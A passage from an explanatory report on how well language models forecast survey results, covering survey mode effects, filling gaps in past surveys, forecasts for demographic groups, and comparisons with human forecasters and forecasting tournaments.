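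The problem probably isn't specific to public opinion. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models also extrapolate too much from past stock returns and give intervals that are too narrow. It seems that models tend to produce much the same percentages for any year when given no earlier results, and to extend a rising series when given one, neither of which helps when a trend is about to reverse.

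### When the interview method changes

Part of the change in General Social Survey results may come from how people took the survey. NORC interviewed most respondents face to face until 2018 and switched mainly to web questionnaires in 2021 because of the pandemic. In 2022 it used both methods. NORC now advises anyone reporting the 2021, 2022 or 2024 results to warn that apparent changes may be real or may come from the new methods.

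A change in survey method can look like a change in opinion. Suppose 60% of people would say yes to an interviewer, but only 50% would say yes on a web form. If the pollster moves half of the interviews online, the published result falls from 60% to 55% without anyone changing their mind.

*Mode effects on survey item measurement* (Tomova, Silverwood and Wright, 2026) reviewed 90 experiments on how the survey method affects answers and found that the effects are generally small, typically below 0.2 standard deviations. Larger effects were more common on sensitive topics such as sexual behaviour, and when only one of the two methods used an interviewer. But 0.2 standard deviations is nearly 10 percentage points on a yes/no question that splits 60/40, so even an effect classed as small could be bigger than several years of real change in opinion.

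*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* compares web answers with face-to-face and telephone answers on 143 questions about attitudes. On 70% of the questions, the face-to-face and telephone answers from 2022 and 2024 were closer to the 2016–2018 results than the web answers were. This remained true after adjusting for demographic differences between the two groups of respondents. Some of the apparent change since 2018 therefore probably comes from the move to the web. NORC points out that the method a respondent ends up using isn't random, so it's hard to say how much.

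The survey method probably doesn't explain most of GPT-4o's miss on same-sex relations, because the share was still 61% in 2022 and NORC used a mix of face-to-face and web interviews in both 2022 and 2024. Ghenis adds that Gallup's separate polls showed a similar decline.

### Filling in years when nobody asked

A survey's past data also has gaps, because pollsters add and drop questions. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) introduced the use of language models to fill these gaps, a task they call retrodiction. They also tried to predict answers to questions the survey had never asked.

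Kim and Lee combine a language model with data from the General Social Survey. The language model, Alpaca 7B, converts the text of a question into a list of numbers. They leave this model unchanged and train a smaller network on the answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 survey questions between 1972 and 2021. The network learns a list of numbers for each respondent and each survey year, and combines them with the question's numbers to estimate the probability that the person agrees. A weighted average of these probabilities across respondents gives the national percentage.

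To test this, Kim and Lee hid the results for about a tenth of the question-year combinations. The average error was 3.4 points for years between two known results and 4.9 points for years after the last known one. Overall, about 74% of the estimates were within 5 points of the real result. That share fell to 17.5% when they hid the results for every year of a question.

To estimate a 2010 result, Kim and Lee's network could use the 2010 respondents' answers to other questions, so what they call forecasting for later years isn't the same as predicting a survey that hasn't happened. It is more like the test in which Bang and colleagues gave a model half of a survey and asked it for the other half. Scrambling the numbers that represent the year barely reduced the accuracy of the individual predictions, so the network seems to depend much more on who is answering than on the year.

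Simple trend lines are a strong benchmark here too. For questions with enough history, the best type of trend line had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the network across all questions. The network did better when only two other years were available (4.7 points against 5.5). With only one known year, its error was 5.1 points. A trend line can't be fitted to a single year, but a forecaster could still repeat that year's result, a benchmark Kim and Lee don't include.

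They also checked 624 estimates against other pollsters' results from years when the General Social Survey hadn't asked the question. The survey dropped its question about busing Black and white children to schools outside their own districts after 1996, but the estimate for 2019 was close to Gallup's result that year. The average error across all 624 estimates was much larger, at 12 points. Most of it probably comes from differences between pollsters, because the General Social Survey's real results differed from other pollsters' by 11 points even when they asked the same question in the same year. Such differences also affect any trend built from several pollsters' results and any forecast tested against a different pollster.

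### Turning points and sudden events

Turning points, where a slow trend reverses, are especially hard to forecast. This happened with opinion on same-sex relations. A forecaster might in principle see a reversal coming, because people are already writing about the cause. Ghenis suggests that the cause here was a backlash during a polarised election year, but he came to this explanation after seeing the result. Opinion also didn't reverse on every issue. Support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from 56% in 2021 to 60% in 2024, while the share of people who thought the country spent too little on racial issues fell from 56% in 2022 to 51% in 2024. A model that had learned only that Americans become more liberal over time would have been right about abortion but wrong about spending on racial issues.

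Persistence is fairly accurate at turning points because it misses only the latest change. Extending the old trend misses by the expected rise plus the actual fall, which is why GPT-4o's error was twice that of repeating the 2021 figure. It can also take several more surveys to tell whether a trend has really turned. For 2030, GPT-4o forecast that 66% would fully accept same-sex relations, with an adjusted 80% interval of 57% to 75%. Acceptance would have to recover by 2 points to reach the bottom of that range.

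Forecasters have much less to go on before a sudden event. Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024, while NORC was interviewing people for the 2024 General Social Survey. *Adjusting the ANES Module in the 2024 General Social Survey Mid-Fielding* (Schapiro, Sparkman and colleagues, 2026) documents how the survey's election questions had to change partway through. A forecast made that spring could have been wrong about which questions the survey would ask, as well as how people would answer.

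Forecasts made after the event weren't necessarily better. For example, some overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. Parikh and colleagues say these overestimates were "10–40%", which must mean percentage points, because the highest forecasts were at least 60% too high in relative terms.

These forecasts also changed very little in response to the campaign. Many systems gave the same figure for Harris several days in a row, and GPT-4o's forecast for Donald Trump never changed. A steady forecast isn't necessarily wrong, since the prompt asked about a November exit poll and a model without search can't follow the campaign from day to day. But the forecasts for Harris were still too high when the researchers averaged them over seven days and compared them with polls from the same dates.

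The first of the five polls in the comparison began five days after Biden withdrew. A forecast that repeated its result would have come much closer to the later polls than the typical model did, because opinion of Harris was close to evenly split throughout.

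## Forecasts for demographic and political groups

Pollsters' clients usually want to know what the country as a whole thinks, and also what groups such as women, people under 30 or Republicans think. A forecast for one of these groups can be wrong about the country's opinion, how the group differs from the country, or both.

Bang and colleagues tested group forecasts on the same weekly YouGov polls they had used to study the effect of including real answers in the prompt. YouGov breaks each result down into twenty groups by demographics, party, ideology and 2024 vote, so 246 questions gave 4,920 group results. They expressed the forecasts' worth as a number of respondents from the group in question, such as Hispanic adults.

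The simplest baseline is to use the poll's overall result as the forecast for every group, which was worth 15 group members. Five of the eleven GPT and Claude models did better than that without seeing any real results, but only Claude Fable 5.2 did so by a clear margin. The models improved enormously once they knew the overall result:

| Model | No real results | Overall result plus the model's own gap | Overall result in the prompt |
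|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 11 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11 | 40 | 51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 81 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 74 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 116 | 163 |

All eleven models beat the baseline once they had the overall result, and did so again on the two later polls that the researchers had held back. On a question that splits a group 60/40, Fable's typical error falls from about 9 points to about 4.

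Only the first column shows how well a model forecasts the groups in an unseen poll, because the other two use the poll's own overall result. Those two columns are relevant to someone who has a national figure without a breakdown, or whose sample includes too few members of some group.

### Why the overall result helps so much

Most of the improvement comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model forecasts that 50% of all adults and 62% of Hispanic adults support a policy, and the poll then finds 43% support overall. The model was 7 points too high for the country. If it made the same mistake about Hispanic adults, a better estimate for them keeps the 12-point gap and adds it to the real figure, which gives 55%:

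group estimate = actual overall result + (forecast for the group − forecast for everyone)

Bang and colleagues applied the same correction to pairs of related questions, and here too it removes the error that the two forecasts share. This shared error is large, since the correlation between a model's errors for a group and for the whole population was between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the model. For Fable, the arithmetic correction removes 77% of the squared error, and putting the result in the prompt removes 83%. So when Fable's forecast for a group is wrong, this is usually mainly because its forecast for the whole population is wrong. It forecasts the differences between groups much more accurately than the overall level of opinion.

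The model should estimate the group and the whole population in the same reply. On 113 questions with results by party, taken from the wider set of new polls, Fable's corrected forecasts were as accurate as a survey of 99 group members when it gave the two estimates together, and as accurate as a survey of 65 when it gave them separately. Estimates from separate replies probably share less of their error, so less of it cancels.

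Forecasting a group's result from the overall result requires a decent model of the gap between them. Bang and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning method on question wording and real group results, but its forecasts were worth only 22 group members. With Fable's forecasts as an extra input, the same method reached 149. Some language models also estimate the gaps poorly. On questions with results by party, forecasts from the three smallest open models were worth 3 to 9 group members even with the overall result in the prompt, while simply copying that result was worth 11.

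Copying the overall result works very well as a forecast for men and for women, because they answer most questions much alike. It was as accurate as surveying 179 members of the group, compared with 34 for the best model that was given no real results. However, Fable beat copying for every kind of group when its prompt included the overall result.

### When errors in two groups cancel

An accurate overall forecast doesn't guarantee accurate group forecasts. Here is an invented example in which half the population is Democratic and half Republican:

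| | Real support | Forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 85% | 70% | −15 |
| Republicans | 15% | 30% | +15 |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The forecast is exactly right for the country but 15 points wrong for each party. The correction above can't fix the party errors because it subtracts the overall error, which is zero.

Morris and colleagues found a similar pattern in THESEUS, their simulated poll. Its average error was 6.6 points for overall results but 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Errors by race, age and education were smaller, mostly between 7 and 10 points. Chance can explain little of this, because the real figures came from about 15,000 interviews and the error for party groups stayed at around 11 points whether the researchers simulated 500 people or 5,000. Unlike an ordinary poll, which is least reliable for its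 smallest groups, THESEUS did worst on the parties, which are among the largest.

Verasight's first and simplest simulation missed Donald Trump's overall approval rating by about 4 points, but its errors reached 30 points in some small groups and averaged roughly 15 points among Hispanic and Black respondents. The model also predicted approval for about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump. The overall figure was close only because the model made a similar number of mistakes in the other direction.

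Direct estimates seem less prone to errors that cancel out across groups. In the weekly polls, Fable's unaided forecasts were worth 31 respondents for the whole population and 27 for the groups. If it had often made large, opposite errors about different groups, its group forecasts would have been far worse than its overall ones. The drop was bigger for some other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, whose forecasts went from 28 to 18.

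### Whether models exaggerate group differences

In the invented example, the model makes the parties too similar. Researchers disagree about whether this is the usual mistake:

| Study | How the model answered | Groups | Simulated gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Base models, one free-text reply per simulated person | Party, ideology, income, religion | About 0.7 times the real size |
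| Grief-Albert and colleagues | Post-trained models, same task | Same | About twice the real size |
| Smith and colleagues at Pew | Simulated respondents | Demographic groups | Too large |
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-5.4, probabilities for each simulated person | Party | Too small |
| Verasight's Senate test | GPT-6 Sol, probabilities for each simulated person | Demographic groups of voters | Too small |

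Three explanations are worth checking: the type of model, the choice of groups and the way of asking.

Whether a model is post-trained affects how large it makes the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave every model the same questions and the same six groups, then compared the difference between each of the 15 pairs of groups in the simulated answers with the difference in the real survey. All three base models shrank the differences to between 66% and 70% of their real size, while all three post-trained models at least doubled them. The post-trained models also ranked the pairs less accurately by how much they differed (rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.59, compared with 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models). But the type of model can't explain Verasight's results, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol are also post-trained and they made the differences too small.

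The choice of groups doesn't explain the conflict either. Democrats and Republicans were among the groups whose differences doubled in one study, but THESEUS made the same two groups too similar.

The remaining explanation, the way the model is asked, fits the results best. The backtests showed that a post-trained model answering as one person at a time tends to pick the most likely answer every time. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, a model that always does this will have every simulated Democrat support it and every simulated Republican oppose it, so a 40-point gap becomes 100 points. If the real figures are 70% and 55%, everyone in both simulated groups supports the policy and the gap disappears. Exaggerating some gaps and erasing others would also explain why these models are poor at ranking the gaps. Picking the most likely answer would also make some answers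 look nearly universal, as they did in Pew's simulations.

A model that states probabilities avoids this problem because it can give a simulated Democrat a 70% chance of supporting the policy. If its probabilities are too cautious, though, every group ends up too close to the middle. Base models avoid the exaggeration by giving varied replies. Some of the shrinkage in their gaps may come from the second model that sorted the replies into answer options, since sorting mistakes reduce the differences between groups. The same mistakes affected the post-trained models, yet their gaps were still doubled.

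Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked the same models for direct estimates for the same groups, but they report the size of the gaps only for the simulated answers, so this explanation still needs a direct test. It also leaves a result from THESEUS unexplained. The simulated Democrats held less Democratic opinions than real Democrats, but simulated Black people, young people and college graduates didn't have this problem, even though these groups also lean towards the Democrats. Morris and colleagues call the difference paradoxical.

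This may result from how the researchers built the population. They took race, age and education from census records, but predicted party, ideology and 2024 vote with a separate regression for each. These three traits are correlated, and few Democrats voted for Trump. Predicting them separately would partly lose that correlation and create too many Democrats who voted for him.

Suppose 90% of Harris voters and 10% of Trump voters support a policy. If 95% of Democrats voted for Harris and the rest for Trump, 86% of Democrats support it. If only 75% of the simulated Democrats have a Harris vote in their profiles, their support is 70%, even if GPT-5.4 answers perfectly for every profile. Gaps by race or age would shrink much less, because those traits are real and the regressions preserve their relationship with politics. Morris and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they could by giving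 the model real respondents' full profiles and checking whether the party gaps grow.

For direct estimates, Bang and colleagues don't report whether the forecast gaps were too large or too small, but their results allow a rough check. Suppose a group is 10 points above the national figure and a model forecasts a gap of 20. Adding that gap to the real overall result gives an error of 10 points, the same as ignoring the gap. If Fable had doubled all its gaps, adding them to the overall result would have been no better than using the overall result alone, which was worth 15, but the combination was worth 116.

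Fable's gaps are also unlikely to have been consistently 30% too small. If they had been, stretching them to the right size would have raised the worth to roughly 190, even though it would also have magnified their other errors. When the researchers used a formula to find the best scaling from other questions, the worth rose only to 123. Fable's gaps therefore seem to be about the right size on average, although they could be too large for some groups and too small for others. Adding the gaps from the weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, to the overall result was worth 11, so they made the forecasts less accurate.

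### Which groups models forecast worst

Several studies find larger errors for the political right. Gong and colleagues estimated how GPT-4o mini's error depended on a group's ideology, race and gender. The error was higher for conservative and very conservative groups than for moderates, by about a sixth of the average error. When the model predicted a group's average answer, its error was larger for very conservative people than for moderates by 6.5% of the response scale. For very liberal people, it was larger by only 1.3% of the scale. Liberals were the group whose agreement with each other the model underestimated most.

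Smith and colleagues also report especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. In THESEUS, however, errors were larger for Democrats than for Republicans. If a simulation pulls both parties' answers towards 50/50, the error will be larger for whichever party is more united.

Gong and colleagues found no significant difference in error by race or gender, but they only distinguished white from non-white people, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Pew's finding about Black adults. A model could be far too high for Black adults and too low for Asian adults and still be right about the two together. Other evidence also suggests that Black adults are harder to forecast. Verasight's first simulation did badly on them, and in the weekly polls Fable's forecasts with the overall result were worth 103 Black respondents and 118 Hispanic respondents, compared with an average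 of 163 for all groups. Verasight also cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that simulated respondents represent majority groups, especially white people, much better than others.

Verasight compared its simulated Senate voters with the group estimates in CNN's Voter Poll. The simulation captured the direction of differences between groups fairly well (a correlation of 0.79), but it was least accurate for people without firm party ties, namely the young, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024. In THESEUS, however, independents were the easiest of the three party groups to predict, perhaps because pulling estimates towards 50/50 adds little error for a group that is already close to an even split.

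A pollster therefore can't assume that the groups one study found hard to forecast will also be hard for another model or method. It is safer to test forecasts for each group of interest with the model and method the pollster plans to use. Black adults and conservatives deserve the closest attention, because forecasts for them were poor in more than one study.

### Groups outside the West

All these group results come from US surveys, so they don't show how well a model can forecast the views of groups such as young Kenyans or rural Peruvians. For African and Latin American surveys, Bang and colleagues report only national results.

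Better models have improved less on Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro than on American polls. On new American polls, Claude Haiku 5.5 was worth 18 respondents and Fable was worth 54. The increase was from 8 to 17 on Afrobarometer and from 10 to 17 on Latinobarómetro. The smallest open model, OLMo 3 7B, did no better on Latinobarómetro than a guess that gives every option an equal share. Bang and colleagues connect the weak results to how little these populations appear online, and recommend that pollsters keep using full samples of real people for them.

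Giving the model a real national result would remove its error about the country as a whole, as it does in the United States. The remaining error would depend on how well the model predicts differences between groups in that country. A model trained on thousands of American polls broken down by party may be poor at predicting how opinion varies by religion or region in Nigeria. A pollster could easily check this with an older national survey by giving the model the overall results, asking it for the group results, and testing whether its answers are more accurate than using the overall result for every group.

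### Noise in the real figures

Survey figures for small groups are uncertain. In its 2026 data on party identification, Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of plus or minus 7.1 points for women aged 18 to 29 (299 respondents) and 3.8 points for women aged 65 and over (1,017 respondents). A forecast for young women could miss Pew's figure by 5 points and still match the views of young women nationally.

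This sampling noise makes good forecasts look worse than they are. The weekly YouGov polls include roughly 170 Black respondents. Without a correction for noise, Fable's forecasts for this group would appear to be as accurate as a poll of about 70 people instead of 103. Bang and colleagues subtract the expected noise, but they subtract slightly less when the model has seen the overall result. The same Black respondents contributed to that result, so if they happened to lean too far one way, the forecast would shift in that direction too.

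The correction may still be too small because it treats the respondents as a simple random sample. If weighting makes each group's sample only as precise as a simple random sample half its size, Fable's average worth with the overall result rises from 163 to 196.

Noise also inflates the differences between groups. If two groups are both evenly split on a question and a poll samples 170 people from each, their results will still differ by about 4 points on average. A model that correctly forecasts no difference would seem to understate a real one. This can't explain why the forecast party gaps in THESEUS were too small, since its real figures came from thousands of people in each party, but it could mislead anyone who judges a model against the group results from a single ordinary poll.

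A pollster can reduce the noise by combining a group's real respondents with the forecast. Bang and colleagues tested this with 25 real members of each group. Combining their answers with Fable's forecasts, which used the overall result, was as accurate as a sample of 186 group members. This is close to the 188 expected from adding the 25 people to the sample size that the forecast alone is equivalent to. With the same 25 people, the best method without a language model was as accurate as a sample of 46. If the sample sizes also add up when more people are polled, combining YouGov's 170 Black respondents with Fable's forecast would be as accurate as a sample of about 270. On an evenly split question, this would reduce the margin of error from about 7.5 points to 6, before any allowance for weighting.

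## Models compared with human forecasters

No published study seems to have fairly tested language models against people at predicting survey results. A fair test would give both the same questions from polls still under way, ask both for percentages, and score them when the results came out. Bang and colleagues compare their sixteen models with earlier polls and simple formulas, but not with human forecasters. The obvious people to test models against would be experienced pollsters, or traders in markets on a president's approval rating.

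The evidence on how models compare with people is indirect. Some of it concerns opinions in surveys that were already finished, and the rest concerns social norms, experiments and world events.

### Guessing how a group answered

Meister and colleagues came closest to comparing models directly with people. They asked crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to estimate how groups such as Republicans or women had answered a question. The workers received the same American survey questions and book questions as the models. For some estimates, they also saw the group's real answers to five similar questions. The researchers left out the international questions because the workers were unlikely to know enough about opinion in other countries.

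The workers' estimates had an average total variation distance of 0.250 from the real answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. The number of respondents a survey needs to match an estimate's accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the estimate's error, so matching GPT-4 would take roughly 1.5 times as many respondents as matching the workers.

GPT-4's lead is modest, and it might disappear if the workers' estimates were averaged. Four workers estimated each question. If 0.250 is the error of a single worker, the average of all four would have been more accurate. Averaging four equally good estimates multiplies the squared error by (1 + 3ρ)/4, where ρ is the correlation between two workers' errors. In that case, the average would have matched GPT-4 at a correlation of about 0.55 and been more accurate at any lower correlation. If 0.250 is already the error of the average, GPT-4's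 lead over a typical worker was larger than this comparison shows.

The comparison is also old, and today's models are much better forecasters than GPT-4. However, GPT-4 may have seen some of the survey results in training, which would have helped it. The crowd workers weren't the best human forecasters to compare it with, since they weren't chosen for their knowledge of public opinion.

People make systematic mistakes about what others think. Meister and colleagues modelled their human test on work by Yudkin and colleagues (2019) on the "perception gap", the difference between someone's estimate of the share of people who hold a view and the actual share. Yudkin and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans each overestimated how many people on the other side held extreme views. Psychologists also study pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately disagree with a view but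 wrongly assume that most others accept it.

A pollster who averages a crowd's guesses removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If most Democrats think Republicans are more extreme than they really are, the average guess of a thousand Democrats will be wrong by about as much as the average guess of ten. A crowd drawn from both parties would do better only if the two sides' mistakes offset each other.

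### Beating individuals and beating their average

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, on a scale from 0 to 9. The study combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Coincidentally, there were also 555 American participants. Each rated 50 scenarios, and every scenario had about 40 ratings.

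The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario, and averaged five replies. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the real averages (an R² of 0.89). They were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers, as the participants had to, it was still more accurate than 553 of them. Three later models did nearly as well.

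But the models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair, because someone who rates a behaviour as inappropriate is reporting a shared norm rather than a personal taste. They cite research on pluralistic ignorance, but that research arguably supports the opposite conclusion, since it shows that people's own views can differ from what they believe the norm to be. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cursing in a bar but thinks others do would rate it as more appropriate than they would expect others to. Strimling and colleagues suggest giving people and models the same prediction task in future.

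The last column of the table shows the estimated number of randomly chosen raters whose average rating would be as accurate as each model. The median standard error of a scenario's average rating was 0.32, with 40 ratings per scenario, so individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, one person's rating is typically about 1.6 points from the scenario's average, and the average of n people's ratings is about 1.6/√n points from it.

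| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Raters whose average is as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | about 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | about 5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | about 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | about 3 |

So a model can beat every individual in a study and still be no more accurate than the average of about six of them. These numbers are small even compared with those for opinion polls, where the best model's forecasts were as accurate as a sample of 49 respondents, although ratings of behaviour and shares of opinion aren't directly comparable.

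Averaging also helps when people really are forecasting, but it can't remove the errors they share. Suppose a group of forecasters all lean 5 points too high on polls about immigration, and their individual guesses scatter around that with a standard deviation of 12 points. Each of them typically misses by √(25 + 144), or 13 points. A model that typically misses by 8 points would beat practically all of them over a long list of questions. But the average of four forecasters would typically miss by √(25 + 144/4), or 7.8 points, and the average of 100 would miss by 5.1. The model could beat the large group only if its own error were below the 5 points that the group's members share.

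*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that crowds usually score better than individuals in forecasting tournaments, and that the same is true of language models. Anyone claiming that a model has "beaten humans" therefore needs to specify whether it beat individual forecasters or their combined forecast. The more relevant comparison for a pollster depends on whether they can ask one colleague or combine forecasts from twenty.

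### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers have compared models with combined human forecasts mainly on predicting the results of experiments. In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which participants read a message, such as an argument for a policy, and then ask everyone the same question. The message's effect is the difference in average answers between those who read it and those who didn't.

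In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans for all 70 in advance. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of Americans along with each experiment's messages and questions, and had it predict how those people would respond. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions to calculate the predicted effects.

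GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation remained high for experiments that had not been published or posted online before the model's training cutoff, so it was not due to memorization alone. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports correlations of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. It used a slightly different set of effects and participants from the final paper.

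However, GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. A correlation is unaffected by this kind of error. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1. Yet the errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, the same as if the model had predicted that none of the messages would work.

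A researcher who only wants to know which message works best can ignore the exaggeration. One who needs the size of the effect could halve every prediction, provided that predictions for new experiments are exaggerated about as much as those for old ones. The norms study has a milder version of the same problem. GPT-5 ranked the scenarios better than GPT-4.5 (R² of 0.91 against 0.89), but its numerical estimates had a larger average error.

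Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined 15 megastudies, large studies that each test many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. GPT-4's correlations were lower for these studies, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Megastudy results may be harder for everyone to predict because the interventions usually have the same aim. For example, twenty messages that all try to increase vaccination are harder to tell apart than messages on unrelated subjects.

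Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science*, study?, found a similar match on a single large experiment about emotions, gender and how people perceive others. They compared the models' combined forecasts with those of 119 experts:

| Forecaster | Correlation with the real effects |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| 119 human experts | 0.87 |
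| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 |

GPT-4's lead of 0.02 is small enough to be sampling error. Even with 100 independent effects, a correlation of 0.87 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.91. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is far too large to be sampling error, and it shows that conclusions about "language models" can quickly become outdated.

People and models also seem to forecast better together. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Lippert and colleagues gave some university participants access to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which made their forecasts significantly more accurate. Adding a second model hardly improves forecasts of opinion polls, because models make largely the same mistakes. Human forecasters' mistakes apparently overlap less with a model's, at least when predicting the results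 of experiments. A pollster already using one model might therefore gain more from adding human forecasts than from adding another model, but nobody seems to have tested this on survey percentages.

### Why predicting an effect is different from predicting a level

A model can predict the effect of a message well while badly misjudging how many people support the policy. Here is an invented example:

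| | Real support | Forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who didn't read the argument | 45% | 60% | +15 |
| People who read the argument | 48% | 66% | +18 |
| Effect of the argument | 3 points | 6 points | +3 |

The forecast predicts the wrong majority in both groups and would be almost useless as a poll. But most of the error is the same in both groups, so it cancels when one group's figure is subtracted from the other's. The forecast correctly predicts that the argument helps, but with twice the actual effect.

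Conversely, a forecaster can make small errors without learning anything about whether the argument works. For example, if a recent poll shows 45% support and the forecaster uses that figure for both groups, the errors are 0 and 3 points, which are smaller than any language model achieves on new polls.

Subtracting one forecast from the other to predict an effect works well only if their errors are very similar, as when a pollster corrects a forecast with a known answer. If each forecast is typically off by 9 points, the predicted effect is still typically off by about 4 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Reducing that to 2 points would require a correlation of about 0.975. The errors could well be that similar for two versions of the same question, put to the same simulated people with one paragraph changed, but they usually won't be for two questions about different policies.

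This may explain why simulated respondents did well on experiments although they usually estimate percentages poorly. If the simulated people are all too liberal, they are too liberal both with and without the message, so the bias may cancel out when the two results are compared. They also tend to give the most likely answer, which could contribute to the exaggerated effects. For example, a message that raises someone's chance of agreeing from 45% to 55% would change that person's most likely answer from no to yes.

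Accuracy for particular groups may also differ between predicting experiments and predicting opinion levels. Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted experiments somewhat better for white and Republican samples than for others. Several studies of opinion levels found larger errors for Republicans or conservatives. These results are compatible because a model could be wrong about how many Republicans support a policy but still correctly predict how much a given argument changes their support.

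The experiments show that a model can match a crowd at predicting how people respond to a message, but they provide little evidence about which would better predict next month's poll. A crowd's shared errors about the level of opinion, such as overestimating the other party's extremism, also cancel out when people forecast effects. The experiments therefore don't test models or crowds on estimating that level, which is the part of the task that causes the most trouble in polling.

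### Forecasting tournaments

Models have improved most visibly at forecasting events. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs regular FutureEval tournaments, where automated systems (bots) compete with ten professional forecasters (the Pros). A typical question from spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. The bots can search the news, and many combine several language models. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, which prevents the copying that Paleka and colleagues warn about.

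For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one and does the same with those of the ten best bots, which it selects using separate questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score for each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
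|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

By summer 2026 the Pros' lead was so small that it could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.935), though the two teams may still differ in skill. In spring, the score was −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have had a modest advantage.

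In spring, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, although the Pros' combined forecast was barely ahead of the bots' combined forecast. By summer, only four Pros ranked above every bot. Part of the spring gap came from the scoring, which adds up points and so penalises forecasters for skipping questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 questions and ranked fifteenth, but it would have ranked fifth by average score.

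Combining forecasts also improved the bots' scores. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. That improvement looks larger than what Bang and colleagues gained by combining models on opinion polls, perhaps because the bots search differently and find different information, whereas Bang's models all worked from memory. Adding weaker bots lowered the team's score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

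*ForecastBench*, a benchmark from Karger, Bastani and colleagues, compares models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

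The superforecasters in that comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates statistically from these to later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy market prices. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

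Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. They apply much less to the Metaculus tournaments, where Metaculus collects new human forecasts each season and compares team with team. Good Judgment cites those tournaments as evidence that people lead "by a large margin", but the 2026 results no longer support that claim.

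Models have also placed near the top in other competitions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that five of the ten leaders of the summer Metaculus Cup in August 2026 were AI systems, though de Neufville works with one of the competing companies. The following month, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported the first win by an AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these specialised systems.

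### From events to survey percentages

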